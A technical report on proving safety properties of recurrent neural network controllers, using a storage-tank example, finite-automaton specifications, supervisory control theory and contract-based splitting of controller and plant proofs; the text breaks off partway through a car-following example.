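# Verifying recurrent neural network controllers and the cyber-physical systems they run

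## Recurrent controllers and why testing them is not enough

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on a physical process, such as a boiler with a thermostat, a drone or an insulin pump. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) is about autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, which run without a human operator. In some of these systems, a neural network picks the actions. The network learns its behaviour from examples or by trial and error, so nobody can check it by reading the code. Verification means trying to prove mathematically that such a system never breaks a stated rule, given stated assumptions about its environment. The proof is harder when the network has a memory, because its next action can depend on everything it has sensed since start-up.

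### The closed loop

A sensor measures a physical process, a controller reads the measurement and picks a command, an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out the command, and the process responds. Engineers call the physical process the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each one's output feeds the other. A run is one sequence of events or states that the closed loop can produce.

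Tuncali and colleagues describe the loop with three equations. The plant's state x changes at a rate that depends on x and the command u, so ẋ = p(x, u). The sensor turns the state into a reading, y = s(x), and the controller turns the reading into a command, u = c(y). In their case study, x holds a car's distance and angle from the path it should follow, and u is the car's turning rate. Substituting each equation into the next gives ẋ = p(x, c(s(x))), which has no outside input, so the starting state determines the whole run. Because the run depends on p as well as c, a controller cannot be judged by itself. The same c can be safe with one p and dangerous with another. For example, a braking rule tuned on dry asphalt may be dangerous on ice.

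A controller of the form u = c(y) is called stateless because its command depends only on the current reading. A stateful controller also stores some numbers m from one moment to the next, so its command is c(y, m) and the loop's full state is the pair (x, m). Stateful controllers are much older than neural networks. For example, the PID controller, the standard controller in industry, keeps a running sum of past errors.

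### Why a controller may need memory

One sensor reading can fit several plant states. A pole that leans five degrees to the right may be falling or swinging back up, and each case needs a different push. A controller that receives only the current angle cannot distinguish the two unless it also stores the previous angle, from which it can work out the velocity. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) models this limit with an observation function, which maps each state of the environment to an observation that may include only part of the state. The controller then picks its action from the full sequence of observations so far.

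Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, compared controllers with and without memory. In one simulated task, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and the controller received the cart's position and the pole's angle but no velocities. The pole's length also changed between attempts, and the controller had to infer it from how the pole responded. A network with memory solved the task every time, while one without memory failed entirely. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target whose position appeared only in the first of 80 observations, and again only the networks with memory succeeded.

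A simpler remedy is to feed a memoryless network the last few readings together. This is enough to estimate a velocity reasonably well, but it doesn't help with a target that went out of view 70 steps ago. To choose how many readings to include, the designer has to know beforehand how far back the relevant event can lie.

Some of these controllers already fly aircraft. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one small recurrent network, with 2,084 parameters and a memory of 16 numbers, and flew it on ten different quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The network receives no description of the aircraft, so it has to infer from the first moments of flight how strongly the aircraft responds to its commands. A linear formula could recover the ratio of thrust to weight from the 16 numbers. The *RAPTOR* page in the PX4 autopilot's documentation lists the controller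 as an experimental module with the warning "Use at your own risk."

### A rule for a tank

Memory also matters because some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, suppose a storage tank has an inlet valve, a drain and a sensor near the top. Three events can occur: the controller fills the tank for one step (`f`), the controller drains it for one step (`d`), or the high-level sensor fires (`h`). The rule is that after an `h`, no `f` may occur until a `d` has occurred.

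A run of the tank is now a string of letters, such as `f` `f` `h` `d` `f`, which we can describe using formal language theory. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives the following definitions. An alphabet Σ is a finite, nonempty set of letters. A word is a finite sequence of letters, possibly empty. Σ* is the set of all words, and a language is any subset of Σ*. The set of all words over {`f`, `d`, `h`} that obey the tank rule is therefore a language.

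A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. Formally it consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. Three states are enough for the tank:

| State | on `f` | on `d` | on `h` | If the word ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
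| Free (start) | Free | Free | Locked | accept |
| Locked | Violated | Free | Locked | accept |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | reject |

On `f` `h` `d` `f`, the automaton stays in Free, moves to Locked, returns to Free, and stays there, so it accepts. On `h` `h` `f` `d`, it moves to Locked, stays there, moves to Violated on the `f`, and remains in Violated after the drain.

An automaton A used in this way is a specification, and its language L(A) is the set of permitted words. A controller that never fills the tank satisfies this specification, and so does one that does nothing. Checking that the tank also does its job requires a separate specification.

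The tank rule is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Once an `f` has followed an `h` with no drain in between, no continuation can repair the run, so the table has no way out of Violated. The rule that every `h` should eventually lead to a `d` is not a safety property. After `h` `h` `h`, it is too early to say that the controller has broken it, because the drain may still come. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give a similar example, that every opening tag in an XML document should have a closing tag somewhere after it. A finite automaton can express this rule too, but a document that fails it at one point may satisfy it a line later.

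Finite automata cannot count without a bound, which limits what they can specify. For example, no finite automaton accepts exactly the valid XML documents, because XML tags can nest to any depth. This limit matters less for plant rules, many of which have the form "not this after that". Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic or as regular expressions, and existing tools convert both into automata.

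In the three-letter tank, a controller that has followed the rule so far only needs to check the last letter, and must not fill if it was `h`. This no longer works if we add a fourth letter, `w`, for a step in which nothing happens. After `h` `w` `w` `w`, filling is still banned, but the last letter is `w`, just as it would be if the sensor had never fired. The controller now has to remember whether filling is banned through any number of uneventful steps. The automaton does this by staying in Locked, but a neural network has to learn to do it.

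### What a recurrent network is

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. It has no loops and stores nothing between inputs, so the same input always gives the same output. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence step by step and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so the same input can have different effects at different times.

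Khmelnitsky and colleagues define an RNN over an alphabet Σ as a tuple R = (k, *f*, h₀, *g*). The hidden state is a list of k real numbers (an element of ℝᵏ), and h₀ is its initial value. The transition function *f* takes a hidden state and a letter and returns the next hidden state, and *g* maps each hidden state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). (The function *f* and the vector h₀ are unrelated to the tank's letters `f` and `h`.) To classify a word a₁a₂…aₙ, the network computes h₁ = *f*(h₀, a₁), then h₂ = *f*(h₁, a₂), and so on to hₙ, and accepts if *g*(hₙ) = 1. The accepted language L(R) is the set of all words that R accepts.

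This definition differs from that of a finite automaton only in that the set of states is ℝᵏ instead of a finite set. The change has large consequences, and one of them appears even in a network small enough to work through by hand. Let the hidden state be a pair (x, y) that starts at (0, 0). On each letter, the new x is 1 if the letter is `h` and 0 otherwise. The new y is max(0, 2y + x + F − 1), where x and y on the right are the old values and F is 1 if the letter is `f` and 0 otherwise. The network accepts if y = 0. On `h` `f` the state goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1), so the network rejects. It also rejects every continuation, because 2y − 1 is at least 1 whenever y is. On `h` `d` `f` the value of y stays at 0 throughout, so the network accepts. The network accepts exactly the words that the three-state automaton accepts. But if `h` `f` keeps repeating, y is 1 after the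 first pair, 3 after the second and 11 after the third, and it keeps growing, so the network passes through infinitely many hidden states to do what the automaton does with three. A trained network is harder to interpret, because its hidden state may have hundreds of entries, none of them labelled with a meaning such as "locked".

A controller has to output an action, and its inputs are usually measurements rather than letters. Akintunde and colleagues define a network of this type that computes each new hidden state as σ(W₁h + W₂x), where h is the old hidden state, x is the current observation, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and σ replaces negative entries with zero. A third matrix turns the hidden state into an action. This network has the same recurrence as the accept-or-reject network but a different output.

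Two elaborations of this cell are common, and *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) gives the equations for both. A long short-term memory (LSTM) cell adds a second memory vector and three gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1, computed by the network at each step, that set how much old memory it keeps, how much new input it writes and how much it passes on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) gets a similar effect with fewer parts. Gates make it much easier to train a network to retain information over many steps. In the cart-and-pole task of Heess and colleagues, where an attempt lasted 350 steps, a plain recurrent network did considerably worse than an LSTM.

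### What tests leave open

To check whether a stateless controller with a handful of possible readings obeys the tank rule, a tester can try each reading once. A recurrent controller has to be tested on whole histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) gives this growth as the reason for using an RNN, which compresses the history into a hidden state of fixed size. The tester still has to try every history. With the tank's three letters there are 3²⁰ words of 20 letters, about 3.5 billion, and a computer that runs a million of them a second needs about an hour. Adding `w` and a letter for a low-level sensor raises the count to 5²⁰, about 9.5 × 10¹³, which would take three years. Doubling the length to 40 letters squares the number of words.

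Many of these histories are physically impossible, since a sensor near the top does not fire on an empty tank, so the count overstates the number of tests needed. In other ways, the calculation makes testing look easier than it is. It assumes a million runs a second, which is a simulation speed, while a real tank takes minutes to fill. Most sensors also return real numbers instead of one of five letters, so there is no finite list of histories to test.

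Testing need not cover every history, because many histories leave the controller in the same internal state. Suppose the network were a finite automaton with m states. Run side by side with the tank automaton, it gives at most 3m joint states. A shortest forbidden word that the network accepts never visits a joint state twice, since cutting out the loop would give a shorter one, so it has fewer than 3m letters. For m = 4, that means testing the 265,720 words of at most 11 letters. A computer can do this in under a second, and if the network accepts no forbidden word among them, this proves that it accepts none of any length. The argument needs a bound on m, which we do not have for an RNN whose hidden state ranges over ℝᵏ. A physical chip stores each number in finitely many bits, so a bound does exist there, but for 16 numbers of 32 bits each it is 2⁵¹², and no test programme could reach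 words of the length this requires.

Without a usable bound, passing tests on short runs does not show how a controller will behave on long ones. Suppose a network for the tank with waiting steps stores the number 1 when `h` occurs, multiplies it by 0.99 at every `w`, and allows filling when the result is below 0.5. It behaves correctly in every test with up to 68 waits after the sensor fires, and none of those tests reveals that it will fill a full tank after 69.

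Something like this happens in trained networks. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found that the predictions of recurrent language models can get much worse on texts longer than those in training. They attribute this to the hidden state, which on long inputs drifts into regions it never entered during training. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), the spread of the values in the hidden state had almost doubled by position 8,192. A short period of extra training, starting from more varied hidden states, let models keep working up to 128,000 tokens. These models are far larger than any flight controller and do not run in a closed loop, so the size of the effect may differ in controllers. The same mechanism could still affect them, because any recurrent network that runs for longer than its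 training sequences may reach hidden states that its training never covered.

By contrast, Eschmann and colleagues trained their quadrotor controller on sequences of 500 steps, or five seconds of flight, and noticed no limit on how long it worked. They flew it through 50-second figure-eights and, many times, until the battery was empty, so they "believe" that it works for flights of any length. They may well be right, and several minutes without trouble are a fair basis for a research drone's next flight. But they are not enough evidence for a plant that has to run for months.

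Good test scores do not guarantee correct behaviour on short runs either. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTM networks to imitate 30 randomly generated automata over five letters and kept only those with more than 95% accuracy on the training words. They then checked the networks against 138 specifications. Each specification allowed at least every word that the original automaton accepted, so a violation meant that the network accepted a word the specification forbids. Random sampling found violations in 122 of the 138 cases. The 95% threshold is low, though, and a long enough search will find errors in a network that gets one word in twenty wrong.

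Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. Seven networks learned to recognise chains of contact between people, like those used to trace an infection, and averaged about 99% accuracy on held-out data. The specification required only that each step in a chain join two people who had met, regardless of the order of the meetings. All seven networks accepted two-person chains that violated it. The valid chains used for training and testing had between 5 and 15 members, and the invalid ones were made by breaking valid ones, so the held-out data was unlikely to expose this error. A test score measures performance on the distribution that the test sequences came from, whereas a controller in a closed loop receives whatever sequences the plant and its own past actions produce.

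A network can also make the same mistake on many related inputs. One of the networks from the first experiment wrongly accepted the word `abcee`. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suspected that the first four letters formed a loop, so they repeated them up to 100 times before the final `e`. The network accepted all the resulting words, the longest of which had 401 letters. In a controller, the plant could trigger a fault of this form after any number of passes around the loop, however long the system had been running.

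## How a system inherits a property from the runs its controller accepts

Proving that a network accepts only permitted words establishes a fact about strings, but the operator of a tank wants to know what the tank will do. Khmelnitsky and colleagues connect the two in one sentence, arguing that a network that controls a system represents the system's runs, so showing that L(R) ⊆ L(A) establishes the property for the whole system. In an extended version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues still present the method as a way "to verify a system that the given RNN controls", but they omit the sentence about runs. Their experiments on random automata and contact chains do not test the argument, because the networks only classified words and did not control a system.

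Written out, it is a chain of two inclusions:

Runs(S) ⊆ L(R) ⊆ L(A)

Here S is the closed loop and Runs(S) is the set of finite words it can produce. If both inclusions hold, every run is a permitted word. The right-hand inclusion, called language inclusion, is a mathematical property of the network, and a later section explains how to check it. The left-hand inclusion, called coverage, requires the network to accept every run. Studying the network's weights cannot establish coverage, because coverage depends on how engineers connect the network to the plant. For example, a network that only classifies the tank's event log at the end of each day can satisfy language inclusion without preventing the tank from overflowing during the day.

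A theorem in Katoen's (2019) lecture *Safety and Liveness Properties* shows why coverage must hold for every run. One system inherits all the safety properties of another if and only if every finite run of the first is also a run of the second. The condition is necessary because, if the loop can produce a word w that the network rejects along with all its continuations, then "w never happens" is true of every accepted word but false of the loop.

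### The network as a gate

The simplest way to get coverage is to use the network as a gate. Before each event, software appends the proposed letter to the history and runs the network on the extended word. The event goes ahead only if the network accepts. Suppose the tank's history is `f` `h`. If someone asks to drain, the network evaluates `f` `h` `d` and accepts, so the drain opens. If someone asks to fill, it evaluates `f` `h` `f` and rejects, so the inlet stays shut.

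Control theorists have studied gates of this kind since the 1980s under the name supervisory control. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe the plant as the language L of all event sequences that are physically possible. L is prefix-closed, which means that it contains every beginning of each of its words, since a sequence cannot happen unless its beginnings have happened. They divide the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. A supervisor is a function V that gives, for each history w, the set V(w) of events it enables next, and V(w) must always include every uncontrollable event. Two rules then define the closed loop's language:

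- The empty word belongs to it.
- A word wσ, meaning w followed by the event σ, belongs to it exactly when w does, V(w) contains σ, and the plant can produce wσ.

An engineer can also build the supervisor as an automaton that runs in parallel with the plant, so that an event occurs only when both can take it. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (2013) writes the resulting behaviour as the synchronous product of the supervisor's language and the plant's. If the two languages have the same alphabet, as *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (2025) assumes, the synchronous product is their intersection.

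The closest precedent for a neural gate is *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, in which Ramadge and Wonham construct the supervisor from a recogniser for a chosen target language. A neural gate uses a trained network as the recogniser. Ramadge and Wonham could derive a recogniser that matches the target language, but a trained network's L(R) depends on its training, so someone has to compare it with L(A) afterwards.

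The following derivation is this report's own. Let V(w) be the set of events σ for which R accepts wσ. If V(w) contains every uncontrollable event for every run w, then the last event σ of any nonempty run wσ is in V(w), so R accepts the run and coverage holds. If L(R) is also prefix-closed and contains the empty word, then Runs(S) equals L(plant) ∩ L(R). The small hand-built network for the tank meets both of these conditions on L(R), because it accepts the empty word and never accepts again after a rejection.

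### How runs escape the gate

Coverage fails if the plant acts before the network has accepted or rejected the action. If the inlet opens while the network is still computing, `h` `f` becomes a run before the network can reject it. Even a careful design can have a narrower version of this fault. Suppose the history is `f`, the software queries the network about another `f`, and the network accepts `f` `f`. If the sensor then fires just before the valve moves, the tank produces `f` `h` `f`, which the network hasn't checked. This can't happen in Ramadge and Wonham's model, because events are instantaneous and the supervisor's choice is already in force when the next event occurs. A real gate needs something like a hardware interlock that holds the valve shut if the sensor has fired since the query.

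Another difficulty is that a run grows one event at a time, so Runs(S) contains every prefix of every run, while a classifier may accept a word and reject its prefixes. For example, a network that correctly recognises complete XML documents will reject nearly all unfinished ones. Suppose the tank's network accepts `f` `f` `d` but rejects `f` `f`. A gate that checks every event stops the tank before it can complete `f` `f` `d`, which makes the tank less useful but no less safe. A gate that checks only after every third event allows `f` `f` `d`, but the tank first produces `f` `f`, a run outside L(R). This is harmless for a safety property, because L(A) then contains every prefix of its own words, so any run that can still grow into an accepted word also obeys the rule.

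Other rules do cause this problem. For example, the rule that a `d` must eventually follow every `h` permits `h` `d` but not `h` alone. A network that satisfies language inclusion therefore has to reject `h`, and the gate would have to prevent the sensor from firing. Ramadge and Wonham avoid this by giving the plant a second language, the marked language, which contains only completed tasks. They call a system nonblocking if every run can be extended to a completed task. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) still uses both languages.

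Events that cannot be blocked cause a more serious failure. Suppose the tank rule is replaced with a stricter one, that the high-level sensor must never fire, and that three fills without a drain bring the water up to the sensor. Suppose also that the network accepts exactly the words that contain no `h`. Then L(R) and L(A) are equal, so language inclusion holds. The gate allows `f` three times, since each fill gives an acceptable word. The water then reaches the sensor, the sensor fires, and the run `f` `f` `f` `h` breaks the rule. The inclusion proof is correct, but the network's rejection of `h` cannot stop the sensor from firing.

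Ramadge and Wonham's central condition, controllability, rules this out. A language K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

where K̄ is the set of all prefixes of words in K, Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and L is the plant's language. In words, take any prefix of a word in K and add an uncontrollable event that the plant can produce at that point. The result must again be a prefix of a word in K. They prove that some supervisor achieves a nonempty K ⊆ L as the exact closed-loop language if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable. For the rule that the sensor must never fire, the language of possible words without `h` fails the test at `f` `f` `f`. Every language does contain a largest controllable part, and in this example a supervisor enforces it by blocking the third fill. If finite automata with m and n states describe the plant and the target, an algorithm finds this part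 in at most mn rounds. The answer may be the empty language, in which case no supervisor can enforce the rule.

The original tank rule causes no such problem, because an `h` never takes its automaton into Violated. A trained network may still reject some words that end in `h`, perhaps because few training examples did. One repair, worked out for this report, is to check the language L(R′) of all words in which R accepts every prefix that ends in a controllable event. A wrapper around R can compute this with one extra bit. The bit switches permanently to "reject" when R rejects an `f` or a `d`, and the wrapper ignores R's output after an `h`. The loop's runs are then exactly L(plant) ∩ L(R′), by induction on length. The empty run is in both sets. A run can grow by `h` whenever the plant allows it, and by `f` or `d` when both the plant and R allow it, and the same conditions keep a word in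 L(plant) ∩ L(R′). The property to prove is therefore L(R′) ⊆ L(A). For the rule that the sensor must never fire, this check correctly fails, because R′ accepts `f` `f` `f` `h`.

The wrapper does not help if the letters are wrong. Supervisory control covers one such case, where a channel between plant and supervisor erases some events. The language must then be observable, a condition explained by Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. For every word in the language, the events that get through the channel must be enough to decide whether a given next event keeps the word in the language. According to *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), a supervisor can realise languages that are both controllable and observable. The tank rule is not observable if the sensor's radio link drops `h`. The histories `f` and `f` `h`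 then look the same to the network, but filling is allowed after `f` and banned after `f` `h`. A gate behind that link has to block some harmless fills or let through some forbidden ones.

Recording a false letter is worse than missing one. Suppose the software records `d` because it commanded a drain, but the drain valve has stuck shut. The recorded word `h` `d` `f` obeys the tank rule, the network accepts it, and the inlet opens while the tank is still full. All three sets in the chain consist of recorded words, so the chain can hold even when the physical tank breaks the rule.

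### The network as a source of actions

Wonham and colleagues note that their field calls an agent that disables events a "supervisor" because "controller" conventionally means an agent that forces them. Most neural controllers force events. For example, the quadrotor network of Eschmann and colleagues computes motor commands rather than accepting or rejecting proposed ones. L(R) has no meaning for such a network until someone defines it.

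This report defines L(R) using the agents of Akintunde and colleagues, in which a function act maps each finite sequence of observations to an action. Each letter is a pair (o, a) of an observation and an action, and L(R) contains every history (o₁, a₁)…(oₙ, aₙ) in which each action aₜ is the network's output act(o₁…oₜ). Every run of the closed loop lies in L(R) because the controller computes each action with act. A wrapper turns the network into a classifier by feeding it the observations, comparing its output with the recorded action at each step, and rejecting permanently after the first mismatch.

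Khmelnitsky and colleagues require a finite alphabet, which means finitely many observations and actions. Controllers often have finitely many actions already. For example, Akintunde and colleagues tested a pendulum controller that could only push with a force of −1 or 1. But its observations were an angle and an angular velocity, both real numbers. To fit the definition, an engineer would have to sort these readings into finitely many bins and give the network the bins as input. If the network still received the raw numbers, two readings in the same bin could lead to different actions, so a word made of bins would not determine what the controller does.

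For the tank, suppose that at every step the controller observes either `h` or silence, written `–`, and then chooses to fill (`f`), drain (`d`) or wait (`w`). There are six letters, and `hw` is the one for a step in which the sensor fires and the controller waits. The tank rule becomes this automaton:

| State | `–f` | `hf` | `–d` or `hd` | `–w` | `hw` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (start) | Free | Violated | Free | Free | Locked |
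| Locked | Violated | Violated | Free | Locked | Locked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The network with a fading memory stores 1 when the sensor fires and multiplies the stored number by 0.99 at every wait. If it waits while that number is at least 0.5 and fills otherwise, then after the sensor fires once and stays silent, the network waits 69 times and fills at the 70th step. The history is `hw`, then 68 copies of `–w`, then `–f`. The network produces every action in this history, so the history belongs to L(R). The automaton ends in Violated on it, so language inclusion fails and the history is a counterexample.

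Under this definition, L(R) contains exactly one word for each sequence of observations. It is therefore prefix-closed, and the sensor can fire at any moment without taking the run out of L(R). The definition thus avoids the problems that a gate has with prefixes and uncontrollable events.

Coverage can still fail because of the machinery around the network. The actuator has to carry out the network's output action, so a human operator who takes over the valve produces histories outside L(R). The hidden state also has to persist for the whole run. If the power fails while the tank is in Locked and the network restarts from its initial hidden state h₀, it then acts as if the sensor had never fired. Its actions no longer match act applied to the full history, so a proof about L(R) does not apply to them.

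A gate restricts events but does not propose them, so the proof holds whatever software or person proposes them. One advantage it has over a network that chooses the actions itself is that an engineer can replace the proposer without repeating the proof.

### Which properties pass down

The chain transfers properties that one can judge run by run, which Katoen calls linear-time properties. Each is a set of allowed infinite words, and a system satisfies the property if all its infinite runs are in the set. Removing runs from a system therefore cannot break such a property. The languages L(R) and L(A) contain only finite words, however, and by Katoen's theorem, inclusion between finite runs guarantees the transfer of safety properties in particular.

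A deadline turns many progress requirements into safety properties. "A drain follows every `h` within ten steps" is a safety property because a violation shows by the tenth step, whereas "a drain eventually follows every `h`" is not. Katoen quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who regarded the version without a deadline as an approximation to what people want. In Lamport's example, people want a program to finish within 100 years, but they prove that it finishes eventually because timing assumptions complicate the proof. A network that chooses actions can meet the ten-step deadline, but a gate alone cannot, because it can't make anyone drain the tank.

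A controller that never deadlocks can still be part of a system that does. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, give the example of two traffic lights that each alternate between red and green on two shared signals, α and β. Either light alone would run forever. Both start on red, but one needs α to turn green and the other needs β. Neither signal can occur unless both lights take part, so neither light ever changes. The same can happen to a gated tank. After `h`, the gate allows only a drain, but an interlock in the plant may keep the drain shut because the next vessel is full, so the tank stops without breaking any rule. Baier and Katoen define their linear-time properties for systems that never halt, and they suggest searching for halting states before checking anything else.

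A system does not inherit the requirement that recovery is always possible either. In an example by Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can close every door but one. The two animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. Suppose a supervisor lets the cat into the next room and then closes every door it can. Its runs are a subset of those a better supervisor would allow, and the animals never meet, but the cat can never return to its starting room. Recovery is always possible only if some continuation leads back from every point, and removing runs can remove those continuations. RWTH Aachen's model-checking course slides pair such branching properties with simulation relations, which compare two systems by the steps available in each state instead of by their runs.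 Preserving "recovery is always possible" requires a relation called bisimulation, in which each system can match every step of the other.

Ramadge and Wonham solve the maze by deleting every joint position in which the animals meet or from which they cannot return to their starting rooms, then taking the largest controllable part of what remains. The resulting supervisor needs only two states. Once either animal leaves its starting room, the other must stay in its own until the first returns.

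Some requirements, called hyperproperties, compare runs with each other. Many come from security. Suppose a neighbour can hear the drain, and the operator does not want the sound to reveal that the tank was full. The tank rule allows drains both with and without an earlier `h`, so if all permitted words can occur, the neighbour cannot tell from a drain whether the sensor has fired. A controller that drains only after an `h` produces a subset of these words, and the neighbour can now infer from any drain that the sensor has fired. The requirement fails because it needs a second run that sounds the same but has no `h`, and the controller never produces one. A subset of the runs does inherit a comparison that needs no extra run. For example, if any two runs with the same observations contain the same actions, this stays true when some of the runs are removed.

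### Safety by doing nothing

A network that rejects every word accepts the empty language, which is a subset of any L(A). Used as a gate, it keeps both valves shut, so only `h` can occur. Since `h` never breaks the tank rule by itself, the system is safe but does nothing useful. Wonham and colleagues recall that the same problem shaped supervisory control from the start, because disabling all controllable events often gives a formally correct supervisor. They therefore looked for the supervisor that restricts the plant as little as possible while enforcing the specification. Such a supervisor exists, provided it observes every event, because the union of controllable languages is controllable and so there is always a largest one.

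Training gives no such guarantee, but a second check can exclude a useless gate. In the 2022 paper, Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe positive specifications, in which a finite automaton P defines words that the network must accept. The procedure that tests L(R) ⊆ L(A) can also test L(P) ⊆ L(R), by checking that the complement of L(R) is contained in the complement of L(P). For the tank, P could accept all words made of `f` and `d` alone. A network with L(P) ⊆ L(R) ⊆ L(A) never blocks a fill or a drain before the sensor fires, and never allows a forbidden fill afterward.

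This does not carry over to a network that chooses actions. Its L(R) is never empty, and the useless controller is one that always waits. A positive specification cannot require both `–f` and `–w` as possible first letters, because the network has only one response to an initial silence. A deadline works better, and the specification language of Akintunde and colleagues can express one with a formula of the form C₁ U^≤k C₂, which means that condition C₂ holds within k steps and condition C₁ holds until then. For example, an engineer could require that the tank reaches its working level within 50 steps and stays below the brim until it does.

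Doing nothing is also not always safe. An exercise in a lecture by Resmerita (2013) is to design a supervisor for a tank with a variable outflow and a two-speed pump. The safety rule is that the tank should not be empty, so a supervisor that keeps the pump off breaks the rule when the outflow empties the tank.

### Words that the plant never produces

Language inclusion can also be stricter than necessary. L(R) contains every word that the network accepts, including many that no physical tank could produce, and a single forbidden word among them makes the check fail. Each run of the loop has to be possible for the plant as well as acceptable to the network, so when coverage holds, Runs(S) ⊆ L(plant) ∩ L(R). It is therefore enough to prove

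L(plant) ∩ L(R) ⊆ L(A)

The network with the fading memory, used here as a gate with the letters `f`, `d`, `h` and `w`, accepts `h`, 69 waits and then `f`, so it fails language inclusion. Suppose the sensor repeats its signal after at most ten waits until someone drains the tank. Each repetition resets the stored number to 1, so before a drain the number never falls below 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the gate never allows a fill. The forbidden word is still in L(R), but this plant cannot produce it, so the system is safe.

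The plant's language is rarely known exactly. A finite automaton M can stand in for it, provided that L(M) contains everything the plant can do. L(M) may contain more, which makes the check harder to pass but not less reliable. The combined check then needs no new method (this step is worked out here). The inclusion L(M) ∩ L(R) ⊆ L(A) holds exactly when

L(R) ⊆ L(A) ∪ (Σ* ∖ L(M))

so that every accepted word either obeys the rule or is impossible for the plant. A finite automaton can recognise the right-hand side, with at most as many states as the product of the sizes of A and M. For the repeating sensor, M needs 13 states: one for a tank with no `h` since the last drain, eleven to count from zero to ten waits since the last signal, and one for impossible words. With the three states of the tank rule, the new specification has at most 39 states, and any tool that checks inclusion in an automaton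 can use it.

By relying on M, the engineer gives up independence from the plant. A proof of L(R) ⊆ L(A) requires no plant model, so it remains valid after someone fits a larger pump or a different sensor, as long as coverage still holds. A proof that relies on M fails if the real plant does something that M excludes. For example, if the circuit that repeats the signal breaks, the tank can stay silent for 69 waits after an `h`, and the gate will allow the fill.

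Verifying a rule about the physical state requires a plant model. Suppose the operator wants the tank never to overflow. The brim is at 10 units and the sensor at 7, and each fill adds 3 units while each drain removes 1. Starting from empty, three fills raise the water to 9 units, and the sensor fires. One drain lowers it to 8. The tank rule now allows another fill, which would bring the level to 11 and overflow the tank. The run `f` `f` `f` `h` `d` `f` obeys the tank rule, so a perfect network for that rule would allow it. The same run would not overflow a tank with its brim at 12 units.

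The same word can be safe in one tank and unsafe in another, so deciding whether a tank overflows requires that tank's numbers as well as the letters. Given those numbers, an automaton with one state for each level from 0 to 10 and one for "overflowed" turns the physical rule back into a set of permitted words, and the chain applies again. This works because the level in the example takes only whole values and depends only on the recorded events. A real tank has a continuous level, and its outflow may vary without producing any letter. Akintunde and colleagues write their specifications directly about the environment's state. For a cart on a track 100 units long, one of their formulas requires the cart to be within 10 units of the start after five steps. To check such a formula, they have to include equations for how the environment moves as well as the network that acts on it.

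## Splitting the proof between controller and plant

A rule about the physical state requires equations for the plant, but an engineer does not have to analyse those equations and the network together. The proof can be split at a contract, which is a condition on what the controller may output for each input. A plant proof shows that any controller meeting the contract keeps the system safe, and a network proof shows that the trained network meets it. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the combination as

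ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. (ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))))

Here N is the network, ψ the contract, S the ordinary software around the network, W the physical world and Φ the safety property of the whole system. The plant proof covers every function f that meets the contract, so it remains valid when someone retrains the network, and only ψ(N) needs a new proof.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the split with a toy example of a car on a line. The car starts at a position p > 0 and must never reach 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The contract requires the controller to pick a v with p + Tv > 0 whenever p > 0. With T = 0.5 and p = 2, for example, it may pick any v above −4. In the plant proof, the car moves at constant velocity for at most T seconds before the next decision, so its position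 stays between p and p + Tv, which are both positive. The next decision therefore also starts from a positive position, and the argument repeats. The network proof has to show that the network's choice of v satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every positive p, which requires no reasoning about motion or loops.

### From a safety proof to a condition on the network

For realistic plants, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, which derives the contract from a proof about the plant. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix ordinary instructions with differential equations. These programs can assign a variable a specific or arbitrary value, test a condition, let variables follow a differential equation for some time, or repeat a block any number of times. The formula [α]φ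 means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α.

Their main example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap and v its rate of change, so that v is negative while the gap shrinks. The safety claim has the form

start condition → [(control; plant)*] p > 0

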